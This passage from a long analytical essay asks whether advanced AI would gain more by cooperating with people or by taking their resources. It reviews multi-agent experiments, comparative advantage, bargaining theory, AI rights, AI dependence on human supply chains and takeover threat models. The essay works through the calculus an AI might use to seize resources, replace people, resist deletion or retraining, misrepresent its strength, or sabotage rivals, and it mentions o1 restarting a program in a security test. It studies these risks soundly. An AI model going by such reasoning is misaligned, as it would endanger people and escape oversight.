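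Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency*, got the opposite result. They gave 1,000 exam-style questions to Llama 3.1 70B, a model from Meta, and compared several ways of using extra computing power:

| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| One answer | 64.3% |
| A vote among ten separate answers | 68.7% |
| Debate among four copies | 70.0% |
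| Five copies that read and improve one another's answers over several rounds | 71.4% |

The last three methods used similar amounts of computing. Debate's lead over voting is small enough to be chance, since a score near 70 per cent on 1,000 questions has a standard error of about 1.5 points. The last method's lead is more convincing. But every group consisted of copies of the same model, so the experiment supports using one model in several ways and doesn't show any benefit from working with a different model.

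Many earlier studies made groups look better than they were by comparing them with a single answer. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, re-examined nine studies, including the three described here that set equal limits on steps, tokens or computing. In the study by Choi and colleagues, a single answer was right 67.0 per cent of the time and a debate among five agents 71.5 per cent. But a simple vote among the agents' answers before the debate was right 74.7 per cent of the time, so debating had made the group less accurate.

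Across eight of the studies, groups scored 4.2 percentage points lower on average than a baseline that used several samples or a matched budget. The ninth study, by Wunderlich and colleagues, favoured groups. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi warns that these nine don't represent the whole literature, since six were sceptical audits. Current groups may also be badly designed. Evans and colleagues point out that researchers have studied human teams for a century, but almost none of their findings have been applied to AI reasoning.

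### Errors that models share

The variance formula suggests that groups of AIs often disappoint because their errors are too similar. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026), five copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 4,900 questions with identical instructions and without seeing one another's answers. They disagreed on only 1,048, or 21 per cent. On the rest, all five gave the same answer, so four of the copies added nothing, whether the answer was right or wrong. Discussion can make this worse, as in the earlier experiment where debate made five copies' answers almost perfectly correlated.

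Using models from different companies helps less than one might expect, because they often make the same mistakes. Elliot Kim, Avi Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). In one set of results, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Two models choosing at random among three wrong options would agree a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Goel and colleagues similarly found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) that models' mistakes become more alike as their capabilities increase.

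One likely reason is that the companies train their models on much of the same text. If so, a hundred AI companies might provide much less diversity than ten that used different data.

Lower correlation may not be enough either. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi combined Meta's Llama 3.1 8B with Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B, a model of similar size. The correlation between correct answers fell by 0.175, but the accuracy of a vote rose by only 0.3 percentage points. A vote corrects a mistake only when most voters avoid it. If eleven voters each have a 60 per cent chance of being right on a yes-or-no question, independently of one another, the majority is right about 75 per cent of the time. If each has only a 40 per cent chance, the majority is right about 25 per cent of the time, which is worse than a single voter.

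### One agent with many methods

A single agent can get almost all the benefits of diversification. The polling company owns all its methods, and the ten algorithms share one machine. Gomes and Selman often got their best results from many runs of the same program. A reasoning model can produce both sides of a debate by itself. The groups in the experiments shared a goal set by the researchers and had nothing to gain by refusing to help. By the tests in the previous section, most of these groups were closer to one agent than to a society.

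An AI company could also train ten models on different data with different methods, then consult them all. This would be expensive, but training ten different models is expensive whoever owns them. Separate owners have an advantage if each can sell access to many customers, because then no customer has to pay for training all ten. This argument relies on gains from trade, so the fact that errors cancel out is not enough to support it.

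So step 4 is half right. Scarcity gives an AI a reason to use diverse methods when their failures differ and no single method is clearly best. To conclude that the AI also needs other agents, we would have to show that they have something useful that it can't easily create or take for itself.

### What separate agents could add

An AI that designs its own critics can vary only what it thinks of varying, so the critics may all share an error it doesn't suspect. A developer who trains an AI independently, with different ideas, teachers and data, might avoid that error without ever noticing it. This would lower $c$ in the variance formula, but the evidence on shared errors suggests that separate ownership alone doesn't lower it very much.

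Separate agents may also have information that nobody else has. A hospital has records it can't legally share, and a farmer knows which corner of a field floods. Tran and Kiela's theorem doesn't apply here, because it assumes that a single agent can read everything the group can.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested this with a task in which five copies of Llama 3.1 8B had to choose the best of four candidates. All five saw four pieces of evidence that favoured the wrong candidate. Another six pieces favoured the right one, but each copy saw only two of these. They could have found the right candidate by pooling their evidence, but there were only a few cases in which all five shared all their private evidence. After debating, they chose correctly 18.2 per cent of the time, less than the 25 per cent expected from guessing.

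The copies that debated did much better than a vote without discussion, which cost about the same and was right only 1 per cent of the time. Communication seems valuable, then, when agents know different things. But the copies did even better when they read irrelevant messages from other problems, so it's unclear how much the content of the debate helped. A single copy that saw all the evidence was right 92.5 per cent of the time. An AI in this position would gain most from getting all the information itself, and would need lasting partners only if they could withhold some of it or if new information kept arriving.

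Independent incentives may be the hardest thing for a single agent to copy. An outside auditor can build a reputation by exposing mistakes, and a competitor can win customers by avoiding them. A critic inside an AI depends on that AI for computing power and instructions, and the AI may stop running a critic that keeps obstructing its plans. A company has the same problem with its internal auditors, which is one reason investors want outside ones. But a checker doesn't always have to be an agent with interests of its own. A compiler can reject a faulty program, and an experiment can refute a theory.

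An outsider with different incentives may also gain by misleading an AI, a risk that the AI's own methods don't have. We can measure the effect by adding the square of any consistent bias to the variance. Suppose an AI can consult ten of its own models with a correlation of 0.6, or ten outsiders with a correlation of 0.1. The average squared error is 0.64 for its own models and 0.19 for honest outsiders. But if the outsiders all shift their answers by 0.7 in the direction that suits them, their error rises to 0.19 + 0.49, or 0.68, which is worse than that of its own models.

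Even when outsiders are honest, each additional one helps less than the last. With a correlation of 0.1, the first ten reduce the variance from 1 to 0.19, and a million more could reduce it only to about 0.1. A powerful AI that wanted independent advice could therefore get most of the benefit from a few partners, and might choose those easiest to control.

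## Whether a stronger agent gains by cooperating with weaker ones

Even if other agents have something an AI wants, the AI might take it instead of paying for it. The usual argument that it would pay comes from the economist David Ricardo, who showed that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. He explained this by comparative advantage, which a party has in a good if it gives up less of other output to produce that good than anyone else does.

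### Trade and theft with numbers

Suppose that in an hour an AI can make 100 designs or 50 repairs, while a person can make 1 design or 2 repairs. The AI is better at both, but it gives up two designs for each repair it makes, while the person gives up only half a design. The person therefore has the comparative advantage in repairs, and both gain if the AI gives the person more than half a design but less than two designs for each repair.

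If the price is one design and the AI needs ten repairs an hour, an hour's work leaves them with:

| | Without trade | With trade |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 10 repairs and 80 designs | 10 repairs and 82 designs |
| Person | 1 design | 2 designs |

The person spends the hour making two repairs and trades them to the AI for two designs. The AI makes only eight repairs itself, which leaves it time for 84 designs, two of which it gives to the person.

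Now suppose that the land and energy that keep the person alive for an hour would let the AI make 20 more repairs. Trade gains the AI two designs an hour, which are worth one repair to it. If it took the person's resources, it would gain 20 repairs but lose the trade, leaving it 19 repairs an hour better off. Even if the person worked for nothing, the AI would gain only two repairs an hour. Ricardo's arithmetic is still correct, but it only compares trading with not trading, and doesn't include the option of taking the other party's resources.

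Courts that protect property could prevent the theft, but they wouldn't protect everyone. If the person owns nothing, they have to buy an hour's upkeep on the open market, where the AI would pay up to 20 repairs for the same resources. The AI would also never pay the person more for two repairs than it would cost the AI to make them. The person's wage could then be a tenth of the cost of living. Someone who owned more land than they needed would be much better off, because they could live on part of it and rent the rest to the AI.

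### The price of a little sunlight

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2024), Yudkowsky argues against the view that superintelligent AIs would leave the Earth alone because the solar system has so much else to offer. An AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would lose only 0.000000045 per cent of its energy by leaving a gap for the Earth. Yudkowsky compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, who had $170 billion, for $77. Arnault could easily afford it, but that gives him no reason to pay.

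To sell him something for $77, you would also need something he wants that nobody else is offering for less. Similarly, people could buy their sunlight only if they used it to produce more of what the AI wanted than the AI could produce with it. Yudkowsky thinks it would be odd if they could. He says that the usual arithmetic of comparative advantage assumes that everyone's labour continues to exist. That wasn't true of horses after cars arrived, because it didn't always pay to feed them. Europeans also didn't always find that Native Americans' labour was worth more to them than the land.

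His argument assumes that at least one AI would want all the sunlight. He expects companies to replace an unambitious AI with one that tries harder, because that is more profitable. His example of trying hard is OpenAI's o1 model in a security test. The program it had to break into wasn't running, so it found a way to start the program and get the answer from it. This shows that a trained AI can be very persistent at a task it has been given, but it is much weaker evidence that an AI would want all the sunlight.

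An AI would also need only a weak reason to spare people, because keeping them alive would take so few resources. A human body uses about 100 watts, so Yudkowsky puts the power needed to keep everyone alive at 800 gigawatts. That is about five millionths of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. An AI that cared about people even slightly could easily provide that much. If it didn't care at all, its reason to spare them would have to come from what they could offer it or what it would lose by harming them.

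### Why we don't trade with ants

Grace (2023) argues in *We don't trade with ants* that ants could do plenty of work worth paying for. She therefore considers it misleading to argue, as people often do, that AI wouldn't trade with us because we don't trade with ants. She estimates that a million ants would eat about $3 worth of sugar a day and might work for $5. For that, they could clear the crumbs from the floor of a small cafeteria, while people charge about $35 an hour for light cleaning. We couldn't get this work by force either, and killing the ants would gain us only some dirt and a few crumbs.

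According to Grace, we don't trade with ants because we can't tell them what we want. They may also lack the memory to keep an agreement for five minutes. If we could communicate, both sides would gain from even a simple bargain, such as honey in the garden in exchange for leaving the house. AI systems can talk to people, so they wouldn't face this communication problem.

Grace concedes that the comparison is less encouraging in another way, because ants can do many things that people can't, while AI may eventually do everything better than people. Communication makes trade possible, but doesn't guarantee that it is worthwhile. People could direct horses well enough to plough fields with them, but still replaced them with tractors.

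Dealing with another agent also takes time. In the first example, trade gains the AI two designs an hour, which it could make by itself in 72 seconds. If explaining the repairs and checking the results takes more than 72 seconds an hour, the AI should do the repairs itself. If the AI became 1,000 times as productive at both tasks, the person would still have a comparative advantage in repairs, but the limit would fall to 0.07 seconds. A comparative advantage can therefore remain even when the gain from trade is too small to justify the time it takes.

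The economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy analysed costs of this kind in *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge* (1992). They argued that the cost of coordinating specialists often limits how far people specialise, even where the market is large enough to support more specialisation. A simple example shows the effect. In a team of $n$ specialists, suppose each produces $10\sqrt{n}$ units but loses $n$ units to meetings and misunderstandings. The net output per member is

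$$10\sqrt{n} - n$$

which is highest at 25 members, and a team of 100 produces nothing. If coordination costs half as much, the best size rises to 100.

AI copies can exchange information quickly, so they could probably divide up their work much more finely than people do. A person who needs written instructions and an hour to read them would slow such a team down. Easier coordination among AIs could therefore increase specialisation while leaving people out.

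### Why costly wars leave room for a bargain

Taking people's resources by force could also bring heavy losses. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why rational states ever fight, given that they know war will bring losses. Whatever the outcome of a war, both sides would have been better off agreeing to it beforehand and avoiding the losses from fighting.

We can apply his reasoning to an AI and humanity. Suppose they are in dispute over something worth 1, and the AI would win a war with probability $p$. Fighting would cost the AI $c_A$ and people $c_H$. The AI can then expect $p - c_A$ from war, and people can expect $1 - p - c_H$. If $x$ is the AI's share in a peaceful settlement, both sides prefer the settlement whenever

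$$p - c_A < x < p + c_H$$

This range exists whenever fighting costs anything, however strong the AI is. But the AI won't accept less than $p - c_A$, so people can keep at most $1 - p + c_A$, which is their chance of winning plus the AI's cost of fighting.

| AI's chance of winning | AI's cost of fighting | Most that people can keep |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.1 | 50% |
| 90% | 0.05 | 15% |
| 99.9% | 0.0001 | 0.11% |

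Whether people could live on the last of these shares depends on what is in dispute. A 0.11 per cent share of the Sun's output would be more than two million times the sunlight that reaches the Earth, but the same share of today's farmland would feed about nine million people. An AI that had to fight for the Earth before it could use the rest of the solar system would therefore have much less to offer.

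Fearon's reasoning gives people an answer to Yudkowsky. If the AI would lose more in a war than the Earth's sunlight is worth to it, it should leave the gap in its collectors. But the AI would suffer the losses of a war once, while it would give up the sunlight every year. Over the next five billion years, the Earth's share of sunlight adds up to about 2.3 years of the Sun's entire output. A sufficiently patient AI might accept very large losses in a war to gain that much energy.

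Fearon found two explanations for why wars happen convincing. The first is that each side has private information about its strength and a reason to misrepresent it. An AI might exaggerate its abilities to get a better deal, or hide them to avoid alarming anyone, so people couldn't tell which of its threats to believe. The second is that one side may be unable to commit to keeping an agreement. He was less convinced by a third, that some disputes allow no compromise, because states can usually offer something else in return.

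The commitment problem is especially serious when power is shifting. Suppose that people and an AI are in dispute over something worth 1 unit this year and 1 unit next year, and that a war now would decide who gets it in both years. People would have a 70 per cent chance of winning now but only 5 per cent next year. Whoever wins, people would lose 0.15 units from the fighting itself, and the AI would lose 0.1.

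- If people fight now, they can expect 70 per cent of 2 units, minus 0.15, which is 1.25.
- If they wait, the AI can offer them the whole unit this year. Next year it will accept no less than 0.95 − 0.1, or 0.85, which leaves them 0.15. Their total is at most 1.15.

The AI would prefer to promise people a larger share next year, but nothing would hold it to that promise once it was stronger. So people would fight now, even if the AI offered them everything it could this year. Powell (2006), who extended Fearon's work, found that large and rapid shifts in power can cause this kind of breakdown. A fast takeoff would be such a shift.

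Peace can also have costs, and *The Causes of War* (Slantchev, 2005) lists them as another reason rational parties might fight. If the two sides have to spend $k$ on guards and inspections to keep the peace, a bargain that both prefer to war exists only if $k$ is less than $c_A + c_H$, their combined cost of fighting. An AI that had to watch people constantly in case they built a rival AI might find that peace cost more than war.

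### Legal rights and repeated trade

Perhaps the most detailed case for cooperation is by a law professor and a philosopher, Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*. They argue that current law pushes AIs and people towards conflict. An AI is its owner's property, so a company may delete or retrain it as soon as its goals differ from the company's. A capable AI would therefore have a reason to resist, and people would have a reason to strike before it did. Their illustrative payoffs are:

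| | People attack | People don't attack |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI gets 5,000, people get 0 |
| AI doesn't attack | AI gets 0, people get 5,000 | 3,000 each |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000 each, although they would have got 3,000 each if neither had attacked.

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the right to make ordinary contracts, own property and sue for damage. An AI could then trade a vaccine for computing time, and a court could enforce the deal. A contract in which both sides promised not to attack wouldn't help, because a successful attack might leave no court to enforce it. In Salib and Goldstein's model, each trade is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 trades each side has gained 5,001, more than it could get from a surprise attack. This works only if neither side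 knows in advance which trade will be the last, because a side that knew would have no reason to hold off attacking after it.

Their model leaves out discounting, and they suggest that including it would in general just mean that more deals were needed. That isn't true if future deals lose value quickly enough. If each deal is worth $d$ times as much as the one before, the value of all future deals is

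$$\frac{3}{1-d}$$

This exceeds 5,000 only if $d$ is above 0.9994. With one deal a day, that means a discount of less than about 20 per cent a year. At a higher discount rate, no number of deals is enough. An AI that saw a 25 per cent chance each year of being deleted would exceed that rate even if it had no other reason to discount the future.

In the model, a successful attacker also gains 5,000 once and nothing afterwards, but the AI in the repair example gains 20 repairs from the stolen resources every hour. If an attacker could earn more than 3 from its winnings in the time each deal takes, the gains from trade would never catch up.

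Profitable trade does not remove the fear of attack. A side that expects to be attacked still gets 1,000 by attacking and 0 by waiting. So even if peace is best for both sides, each has to trust the other not to strike first.

Salib and Goldstein cite studies of human conflict in support of trade. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims historically traded with each other have less religious violence today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. Both studies suggest that trade can reduce hostility, but neither covers a case where one side could produce far more with the other's land than its owners could.

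They limit their argument to AIs that couldn't reliably overpower humanity, since stronger ones might need nothing from people and face no risk in attacking. They also acknowledge that comparative advantage protects people only if the AI is short of something people don't need to live. An AI short of energy would have a strong incentive to "let humans starve in the dark", while one short of computer chips could hire people and pay them in energy.

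The example of chips is probably too optimistic in the long run. Making chips takes energy, land and materials, so an AI short of chips now could use people's resources to make more. Trade might protect people until the AI had new factories.

### Coalitions and reputation

A two-player model also leaves out other agents who might object to an attack. Millidge, who made the earlier argument from ecology in his talk, thinks competition often produces cooperation, because a group that works together can defeat individuals who don't. The conditions he lists for this include roughly equal power, gains from working together, repeated dealings, and memories good enough to support reputations.

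Equal power matters because it makes coalitions effective. Millidge distinguishes an agent that is stronger than any other single agent from one that is stronger than all the others combined. An AI with a strength of 40 could defeat any one of ten rivals that each have a strength of 10, but it would have to behave well if any five of them would unite against it. If it had a strength of 150, even all ten together couldn't restrain it.

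Millidge thinks AIs might meet some of these conditions better than people do. They could remember every past deal and perhaps read one another's internal states, which would make cheating harder. Other differences would make cooperation less likely. An AI that wanted only paper clips and another that wanted only staplers would have little to offer each other. People also follow rules such as "thou shalt not steal" partly because it's too hard to work out when stealing would benefit them. An AI that could work it out might follow the rule only when doing so benefited it.

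A coalition of AIs wouldn't necessarily protect people, because the five AIs in the example can restrain the leader without human help. Other AIs might stop trusting an AI that robbed people, but only if they took the robbery as a sign of how it would treat them. They might not, just as people usually still do business with a farmer who sends cattle to slaughter.

### The insurance argument

Ryo, the LessWrong writer whose version of steps 3 and 5 appeared earlier, offers a reason to protect even those who are too weak to be useful. The argument treats kindness to the weak as insurance:

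1. Any agent may one day meet a stronger one.
2. Some stronger agents will treat it as well as it treated agents weaker than itself.
3. Sparing the weak costs little, while being destroyed costs everything.
4. The rule has to apply at every level. If agents protected only those above some level of strength, a stronger agent could set the level higher and leave them out.

Ryo concludes that a rational agent should cooperate with weaker agents at every level, even if it has never met a stronger one. Agents that have had no contact could work out the same rule separately and follow it when they meet.

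Sparing people works like insurance for the AI. If sparing them uses up a share $k$ of everything the AI has, and a good record would save it from destruction with probability $q$, the AI should spare them whenever $q$ is greater than $k$. By Yudkowsky's figure, $k$ is about one in two billion, so even a tiny chance of meeting a stronger agent that would spare the AI for its good record would be enough.

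However, the AI can imagine many other stronger agents. One might reward it for using every watt, and another might punish it for sparing a species that the stronger agent considered dangerous. Even tiny premiums add up, and Arnault would run out of money after about two billion payments of $77. Ryo therefore has to show that agents who reward kindness are more likely than those who reward something else. Ryo argues that an alliance open to the weak as well as the strong can attract the most members.

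In one of several objections to Ryo's posts, a reader told a story about gazelles who warn a lion that dragons may punish its cruelty. The lion sees no dragons and eats the gazelles, and lions like it have more cubs than lions that believe the warning. Ryo replied that the universe is 13.8 billion years old, so a new AI can't rule out older and stronger ones that it might meet only after millions of years. But Ryo accepted that if intelligent life is rare and very far apart, an AI could reasonably ignore the argument.

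The long wait is a problem in itself. If an AI cared about each year 0.001 per cent less than the year before, it would care about a meeting ten million years from now roughly $10^{43}$ times less than about one today, so the insurance would be worthless to it.

Another reader asked what would enforce an agreement between agents of very different strength, and whether people trade reliably with mosquitoes or buffalo. Ryo answered that the alliance would give more power to agents that helped others, and would use investigators and cryptographic proofs to check their records. Checking them might be difficult, since an AI that destroyed its weaker neighbours would have years to falsify its history and nobody would be left to contradict it.

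It is also unclear why the stronger agents would keep to the rule. Each gains by keeping to it only if a still stronger agent will reward it for doing so. As one reader pointed out, an agent that knew it was the strongest of all would have no reason to be kind. The second strongest would then expect no reward from it and would have no reason to be kind either, and so on down to the weakest. Uncertainty about who is strongest can stop this chain of reasoning, and Ryo relies on that uncertainty. But selfishness is also stable, because if no strong agent rewards kindness, no weaker agent gains by being kind. So even if all of Ryo's premises are possible, agents might never come to cooperate.

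The last objection was that an alliance with the weak might use more resources than it gained, and that a civilisation that seized everything it could might expand faster than one that stopped to help its neighbours. Ryo suggested that the alliance could protect the weak in small "islands of bloom" with very few resources and put the rest into growing, but admitted that it isn't obvious whether complete selfishness would win or lose such a race. An AI that was only half convinced by the argument for cooperating might also do the minimum for people as insurance, and they would then survive without living especially well.

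### When cooperation pays

The repair example can show which of these conditions matter most. In each case below, the person's work gains the AI the equivalent of one repair an hour, before subtracting anything the AI loses by dealing with them. Except where noted in the table, the person's resources are worth 20 repairs an hour to the AI, and it can take them freely.

| Condition | What pays the AI best |
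|---|---|
| Nothing protects the person | Taking the resources |
| A court charges it 25 repairs for each hour it keeps stolen resources | Trade |
| Taking the resources means a conflict that costs 500,000 repairs, and the AI plans one year ahead | Trade |
| The same conflict, but the AI plans ten years ahead | Taking the resources |
| The resources are useless to the AI | Trade |
| The resources are useless to the AI, and dealing with the person takes it two minutes an hour | Leaving the person alone |
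| The court still charges 25 repairs, but the AI is now 1,000 times as productive | Taking the resources |

In the conflict rows, theft leaves the AI 19 repairs an hour better off than trade. Over one year it gains about 166,000 repairs, which is less than it loses in the conflict, but over ten years it gains nearly 1.7 million, which is more. Patience therefore favours conquest if what the agent can seize will be worth more every year than what it can earn by trade. Patience is usually thought to favour cooperation, because a patient agent cares about future deals and its reputation.

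The AI has a reason not to steal if property is secure and conflict would harm it, and a reason to trade if trading is easy. Even without courts, it could have a reason not to steal if rivals would unite against a thief or a stronger agent might punish theft later. If the AI is confident that nobody can punish it, it has a selfish reason to cooperate only while people are worth more to it than their resources.

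The last row is the most worrying for people. When the AI becomes 1,000 times as productive, the stolen resources are worth 20,000 repairs an hour to it, but the person can still make only two. A penalty meant to protect the person would have to grow as fast as the AI's ability to use what it could steal.

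## Whether one AI could do without everyone else, or overpower them

An AI that took people's resources would also lose the work those people did for it. Today the AI would then stop working, because people run the mines, factories and power stations that AI systems depend on. To take what it wanted safely, an AI would have to be able to manage without those people and be stronger than everyone who might resist.

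### What an AI needs from people now

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, proposed a test of independence in January 2026 in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. Under this test, a population of AIs is self-sufficient if it could keep making copies of itself indefinitely after every human suddenly died. Better software might let the AIs fit more copies onto their existing chips for a while, but those chips would eventually wear out. The AIs would then need robots to mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers and chips, and build and power new data centres.

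Chips may be the hardest of these to replace. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate with the journalist Timothy B. Lee, Cotra says the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC is the bottleneck and isn't expanding fast enough to meet the demand she expects in a year or two. TSMC relies on foreign suppliers such as ASML, the Dutch company whose machines print the circuits. According to Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), no country could make chips alone without a huge short-term loss of output.

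Electricity supply is also slow to expand. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, models an investment boom that begins when AI can do all the cognitive work people do. Binder estimates that even during this boom, electricity generation would take about four years to double.

Many repairs still need people. Mark Neyer, who worked on the reliability of Google's data centres, says it is very hard to get a robot to reconnect an optical cable reliably. Lee adds that such jobs are scattered around the world. If an essential material comes from a mine in Chile, somebody has to be there to do what the machines can't. An AI also needs somebody to run the experiment when it tests a new drug or material. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people to sustain them, and Lee agrees. Nobody seems to have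 counted them, and Cotra would like somebody to map the whole supply chain and track how the number changes.

### Protecting the supply chain or replacing it

*Questions about "formalizing instrumental goals"* (Neyer, 2022) argues that an AI's dependence on others could make it extremely gentle. Any of its parts might break at any time, and it wouldn't fully understand the economy that makes the spares, so it might accidentally destroy itself by harming the wrong people. Its safest policy might be to look after all the complex agents around it. Neyer also doubts that replacing people would be worth the trouble, because the same human body can unplug a cable or debug a neural network, repairs itself, and runs on about 90 watts.

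The AI researcher Richard Ngo replied that this was a good argument against killing everyone suddenly, but not against automating their jobs one at a time. He also pointed out that rulers who needed cheap labour have often enslaved people rather than treating them well. Another commenter, Donald Hobson, said that people take a long time to train and may turn against the AI. They also need food, and he put photosynthesis at about a tenth of the efficiency of solar panels, so by his estimate the land that feeds a 90-watt person could power 900 watts of machinery. He thought it wouldn't matter if robots took ten times as long as people to do each task, as long as they were reliable and could build more robots.

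Neyer accepted that an AI might keep people alive only until it could replace them. He expected a hostile AI to try to control people until then, perhaps through a single world government.

A simple example shows how long an AI's need for people might protect them. Suppose that replacing people this year would carry a 20 per cent risk of destroying the AI, that this risk halves each year as robots improve, and that people have a 2 per cent chance of shutting the AI down in each year it waits. After three years, the risk from replacing people would be 2.5 per cent. Waiting a fourth year would reduce that risk by only 1.25 points while adding about 2 points of shutdown risk, so the AI would have the best chance of surviving if it replaced people after three years. If the yearly chance of shutdown were only 0.1 per cent, it would do best to wait seven.

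Neyer's argument is reassuring only if the AI knows how little it understands the economy. A commenter, Aaro Salosensaari, suggested that an AI might wrongly believe it understood the economy well enough to replace it. It could then wreck the supply chain that both it and people depended on.

### Knowledge that nobody has collected

Lee thinks an AI might also lack knowledge that only workers have. Thousands of semiconductor workers in Taiwan know details such as which settings prevent a fault in one particular machine. If everyone in the industry disappeared but left their machines and textbooks behind, Lee thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories.

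The economist Friedrich Hayek made a more general argument in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). Much of the knowledge an economy depends on concerns particular times and places, such as which ship is about to leave half empty. Each person has only a little of it, and a central planner couldn't collect it all and act on it before it went out of date. Prices let people use this knowledge without anyone having to collect it all. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and manufacturers use less of it without having to know why the price rose.

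Hayek's argument is a serious problem for an AI that tries to run everything from one data centre. But an AI could put a copy of itself in every ship and factory, let each copy act on what it sees, and use something like internal prices to allocate resources. If the copies shared a goal, the system would be decentralised and still be one agent. Knowledge of what people want is harder to collect, but an AI needs it only while it deals with them.

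The AI can't put copies everywhere until it has enough machines and sensors. Until then, much of the knowledge stays with people, who can refuse to share it. Cotra doubts they will refuse, because companies can make money by training AI to do the work of chip-factory staff. She also expects AI to get better at learning unfamiliar tasks from textbooks and by trial and error. Lee agrees that companies would try to automate this work. Workers may therefore hand over the knowledge that makes them hard to replace long before any AI tries to do without them.

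### How soon AI could sustain itself

Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population could exist within five years and is more likely than not within ten. Lee's median estimate is 50 years. He puts the chance of such a population existing within 20 years at less than 10 per cent, and the chance of it never existing at 10 or 20 per cent.

They disagree mainly about robots. Cotra thinks today's humanoid robots are of little use mostly because the AI controlling them isn't good enough. Binder's history of remote control supports her, since it shows that fairly simple machines can do skilled physical work if something competent controls them. People have used mechanical arms to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and have since used remote-controlled machines to build underwater structures and perform surgery.

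But those machines only had to work where sending a person was impossible or dangerous. Lee argues that a robot workforce would also have to be cheap, durable and easy to repair. A human body can work for decades, while a robot that goes back to the factory every week with a worn elbow motor costs more than it earns. He describes a company whose delivery robots seemed to work well six years ago. The company has grown a lot since, but its robots still aren't everywhere. He expects it would take another 10 to 20 years to get from the first prototype with all the abilities of a human body to hundreds of millions of affordable robots.

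Binder's estimates are between these views, although he doesn't predict when AI will be able to do all cognitive work. He used US government tables of what 402 industries buy from one another to calculate how fast an economy could grow if robots did all the work and its output was used to build more factories, power stations and robots. Output could double roughly every year, but the economy would take several years to reach that pace because it would start with very few robots. Even if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow about 20-fold before running short of workers, because people could move to those tasks from all the others.

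Dependence can therefore fade long before it ends. In a later post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra describes three thresholds for any industry:

- Adequacy: without people, the machines could still produce something, however little.
- Parity: losing the AIs would reduce output more than losing the people.
- Supremacy: output would rise if the people left.

AI has reached supremacy in chess, since a human partner adds nothing to a chess program. It hasn't reached even adequacy in farming, because tractors and harvesters would stand idle without people. Cotra expects AI to reach adequacy in AI research in the next couple of years and supremacy about three years later. Making and powering chips would follow as AI spread through the supply chain and controlled more robots.

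Until an industry reaches adequacy, people can stop it by refusing to work, at least if they refuse together. Between adequacy and supremacy, it still gains from human help but can continue without it. Lee thinks that a decade or more before full self-sufficiency, an AI could run a society by telling people what to do through earpieces. He says this would take tens of millions of people and doubts they would tolerate it. Cotra thinks the number might fall to thousands. If so, an AI might need only a small group of willing or coerced helpers, even if everyone else opposed it.

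An AI would depend on people forever only if they could provide something that nothing else ever could. Lee comes closest to naming such a thing, since he thinks human hands might always be better at some tasks because living tissue repairs itself. But he also expects that enough intelligent AIs would probably find a way around this. The evidence supports dependence for years or decades.

Even without people, a single AI might need partners. Cotra's test applies to AIs as a group. If one AI makes the chips and another with different goals runs the power stations, they still depend on each other. A single AI would be independent only if it controlled the entire supply chain.

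### Stronger than anybody, stronger than everybody

Cotra considers it plausible that AI systems could control the world while still relying on people for important physical work. To do this, an AI would need what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage. Forethought quotes his 2014 definition, which requires a lead in technology and other areas large enough to "achieve complete world domination". An agent with this advantage might choose not to use it, so having it doesn't necessarily create a singleton, meaning a single decision-maker at the top. A singleton could also form by agreement, without anyone being strong enough to impose it.

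What matters for this kind of advantage is relative power. If two AIs improve along the same exponential path, one is $L$ months ahead, and capability doubles every $D$ months, then the leader is

$$2^{L/D}$$

times as capable as the follower. The same six-month lead can therefore be worth very different amounts:

| Capability doubles every | Advantage from a six-month lead | Lead needed to outweigh 100 equal rivals |
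|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.4-fold | 80 months |
| 3 months | 4-fold | 20 months |
| 1 month | 64-fold | 6.6 months |

The last column uses the distinction from Millidge's talk between being stronger than anybody and being stronger than everybody. With monthly doublings, the leader is 64 times as capable as any single rival, but 100 equal rivals together are about 1.6 times as capable as the leader. This safety is fragile, because the leader would have matched all of them combined if it had been another three weeks ahead.

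The sums also assume that the rivals' strengths add together, which may not be true. Kokotajlo, whose case for dominance is covered below, says that the best warships of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, and that one ship of a new type could often defeat an entire fleet of the old. A hundred obsolete fleets might do no better than one. The rivals also have to unite before the leader defeats them one at a time. On the other hand, an AI that is 64 times as good at research may have no more factories or weapons than its rivals, so its lead in power could be much smaller than its lead in capability.

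An AI's rivals may not be on people's side. Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* argues that even AIs of roughly human ability could have the advantage if they outnumbered people, had more resources, and coordinated against them, so no single AI would have to be stronger than everybody.

### When the leader reaches a ceiling

A limit on capability doesn't prevent a temporary advantage. Suppose that capability doubles every month, that everyone faces the same ceiling at 1,024 times the starting level, and that one follower is six months behind the leader.

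| Months since the leader started | Leader | Follower | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 16 | 64-fold |
| 12 | 1,024 | 64 | 16-fold |
| 14 | 1,024 | 256 | 4-fold |
| 16 | 1,024 | 1,024 | None |

The leader stops improving after ten months, and the follower catches up six months later. If the leader does nothing with its lead, the two end up equal. But it might use its lead to sabotage the follower or take resources the follower will need.

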